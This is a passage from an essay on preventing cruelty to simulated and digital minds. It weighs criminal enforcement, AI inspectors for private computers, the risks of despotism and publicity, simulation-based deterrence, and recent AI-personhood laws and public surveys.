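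The main difficulty is catching the torturers. If the penalty is twenty years in prison and the police catch one torturer in 10,000, torturers serve an average of about 18 hours each. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does, so longer sentences would be a poor substitute for better detection.

Neighbours and vets report cruelty to dogs, but no neighbour would hear a simulated prisoner, and his owner could delete him before the police arrived. Police would find it easier to catch people who trade captive minds, because traders have to deal with strangers who might be informers. Stopping the trade would prevent a lot of torture, since one seller could supply thousands of buyers. But it wouldn't stop a torturer who made her own scans and told no one, or one who moved to a country where the trade was legal.

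Criminal law is no use against a torturer who controls the police. Althaus and Baumann have therefore looked for ways to keep malevolent people out of power, including political reforms, research into malevolent traits, and selecting against those traits when people choose whose brains to emulate. These measures are promising because the worst harm would probably come from the few people who controlled the most computing power.

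Screening would be unreliable, though. A patient sadist can learn to give kind answers to a questionnaire, and whoever runs the tests could exclude rivals by calling them malevolent. Screening also wouldn't affect private torturers.

### Watching private computers

Reliable enforcement seems to require knowing what is running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services.

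They also suggest a way to inspect a computer without exposing its owner's private life. The inspector would itself be a digital mind, and the inspection would have three steps:

1. The inspector gets full access to everything on the computer.
2. It reports whether criminal activity is taking place.
3. It discards its memories of the inspection.

The inspector might read a woman's love letters, but only its verdict would leave her computer. Its code could be open source, so that anyone could check how it worked. This would improve on an ordinary search, because a human inspector could promise to forget the letters but couldn't forget them on purpose.

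It would still intrude on innocent people. If such inspectors checked all billion owners in the worked estimate, caught all 100,000 torturers, and wrongly accused one innocent owner in a thousand, they would accuse about a million innocent people, and ten out of eleven accusations would be false. Somebody would have to investigate each accusation, presumably by looking at the computer and remembering what was on it.

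The inspectors might miss some torturers too. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Computers can already compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, though very slowly. If this became fast enough to run a mind, an inspector without the key would see only meaningless numbers. A government could require everyone to hand over their keys, but a torturer could give up the key to something harmless and hide the rest.

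An inspector clever enough to recognise torture might also be conscious. Checking a billion computers would then mean creating a very large number of minds, some of which would witness torture and have the memory erased. A non-conscious inspector would be better, if it could recognise torture.

The intrusion would be far worse for people who are themselves software, because searching the computer they run on would mean searching their minds. Bostrom and Shulman say regulations may even need to restrict mind crime inside an AI's private thoughts, which would leave some minds with no private thoughts at all.

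The most serious objection is that whoever controls the programs that look for torture could change them to search for banned books. Bostrom and Shulman say that drug laws, gambling laws and minimum wages might also have to apply inside computers, if most of life takes place there. They warn that advanced AI could help despots become more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. Exact copies of loyal minds could enforce tyrannical rule as reliably as they could enforce the rights of minorities.

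This threatens the prisoners as well as everyone else's freedom, because the ruler might be a torturer. In the worked estimate, one owner in 10,000 is cruel, so together they have about a ten-thousandth of all private computing power. A cruel ruler who seized all of it and used it the same way could cause 10,000 times as much torment as all of them combined. If monitoring stopped every cruel owner but raised the chance of such a ruler by more than one in 10,000, we should expect it to do more harm than good.

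Few despots would use everything they had for torture, so monitoring could be worth a somewhat larger risk of despotism than one in 10,000. A cruel ruler might also come to power without monitoring, so only the added risk counts against it. But a system that can inspect every computer would greatly help anyone who wanted to stay in power, and it would be hard to guarantee that it adds as little risk as one in 10,000.

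Open source code addresses only part of this objection. Owners would also need to know that the published program was the one running on their computers, that it deleted the data it inspected, and that nobody could secretly add to its list of crimes. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise AI security forces jointly, and such groups could also supervise inspectors. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, which would make it rash to set up universal monitoring before anyone knows whether there are minds to protect.

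A more limited scheme would inspect only very large computers, investigate the trade in captive minds, and require a warrant to search anything else. It would leave many minds captive on smaller private computers, but it would cover the machines that could do the most harm without letting anyone monitor every home. Some of the largest computers might belong to the government, so someone independent of the government would have to inspect those.

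### Fear of being simulated

Bostrom argues that people who might be simulated have an extra reason to behave well. This could deter posthumans from torturing simulated minds, even without inspectors. They would have to consider that their own simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds and perhaps after death. Those simulators would have the same worry about whoever might be simulating them. Bostrom describes a "truly virtuous circle" in which the more reason each civilization has to be moral, the more likely it is to judge its own simulated people on moral grounds.

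The obvious reply is that nobody knows what the simulators' standards are. A posthuman tempted to torture somebody would have to estimate:

chance that she is simulated × (chance that simulators punish cruelty − chance that they reward it)

This assumes that the reward would be as large as the punishment. Suppose she thinks there is a one-third chance that she is simulated and, if so, a 2% chance that her simulators would punish her and a 1% chance that they would reward her. Her net risk of punishment is then one in 300. If she thought that punishment and reward were equally likely, she would have no reason to hold back.

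A simulator who wants entertainment might reward violent characters by keeping them around. A simulator studying history would neither reward nor punish them. If kind civilizations don't simulate painful histories, whoever simulates a world with torturers in it is probably not kind.

Many torturers in our world have died comfortably in old age. If we are simulated, our simulators don't reliably punish cruelty in this life, and any punishment must come later. Fear of hell is a similar deterrent, but believers have still tortured people, sometimes in God's name. Bostrom's argument might give a cautious, selfish posthuman a slight reason to be kind, but it would hardly deter somebody who badly wanted a victim.

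### The danger of publicity

Discussing these dangers could make them worse. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler warns that most attempts to reduce sadism, and even research on it, might spread the ideas that encourage it, and so raise the chance of an outcome that Buhler thinks is very unlikely by default. Buhler therefore wants to know whether cruelty has become more or less common when people have learned more about it, and whether surveys or experiments could help answer this.

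The AntiNorn's website is a small example of the hazard, since it gave visitors both the idea of torturing norns and the norns themselves. But Buhler allows that publicity might also persuade people that sadism is horrible and lead some people with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. Novels such as *Surface Detail* have already made the general idea widely available, so discussing laws and inspections probably adds little to the danger. Detailed instructions for making a mind suffer would add much more and would do little to help anyone prevent the suffering.

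Buhler also warns that reducing sadism could have unexpected effects on other risks. For example, it might increase the number of agents that keep control over the distant future, which could lead to more conflict between them. This is a reason to study a measure before adopting it, but the same concern applies to almost any attempt to improve the distant future.

### What exists so far

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company did this mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems, though it remained highly uncertain whether such systems had any moral status. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had shown "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. Apparent distress is weak evidence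 of real distress in a system trained on human writing, but the measure took little effort.

Anthropic's models could end conversations only in its consumer chat products, and only as a last resort or when a user asked them to. The user could then start a new conversation at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, much as Coco's owner did with her digient. The measure also depends on the company running the model on its own computers, so it would not protect a mind on a torturer's private machine.

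Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" (quoted in Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*).

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI personhood rather than protect it. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. A Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law in September 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that her bill would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. That provision could be useful against someone who tortured simulated minds and blamed the software.

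A government can outlaw cruelty to beings it doesn't recognize as persons. Idaho's law denies personhood to artificial intelligence and nonhuman animals in the same sentence (*Idaho Legislation*), yet the state punishes people who torture dogs. Idaho has no law against torturing digital minds, but it could pass one.

Bills that declare AI incapable of feeling would be a much bigger obstacle. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare them non-sentient, and it defines AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". An emulated human brain seems to fit that definition. If so, Ohio courts would have to treat a copy of someone's great-grandmother as unable to suffer, regardless of the scientific evidence.

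The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws and bills because none has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests making legislators vote again after ten years, or whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience, and a similar committee could advise on digital minds.

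Surveys suggest that the public has some sympathy for digital minds, but few surveys cover torture. Dreksler and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. In both groups, more people agreed than disagreed that an AI system with subjective experience should have some legal protection. But both groups supported protecting the welfare of such systems much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses.

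Many Americans would rather nobody built such systems. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 66% of a nationally representative sample in late 2024 supported banning the development of sentient AI, as did 57% of a second sample recruited through the survey platform Prolific. But in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban and 41% disagreed. Part of the gap may arise because Pauketat and colleagues didn't count people who had no opinion. People may also support a ban to protect humans rather than the simulated minds, since most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity.

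In an earlier American survey, about 82% of respondents agreed with protecting sentient AIs from people who would intentionally inflict mental or physical pain on them. Respondents also had more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for video-game characters, so people might disapprove less of torturing simulated minds if the torturer described them as game characters.

The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were more cautious about future opinion. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would think digital minds should have basic protection from harm. Some expected support to grow as people talked to minds that seemed sentient, or as greater wealth allowed societies to show more concern for them. Support from half the population might be enough to pass a law against cruelty, but the law would be hard to enforce in private homes if the other half saw no need for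 it.
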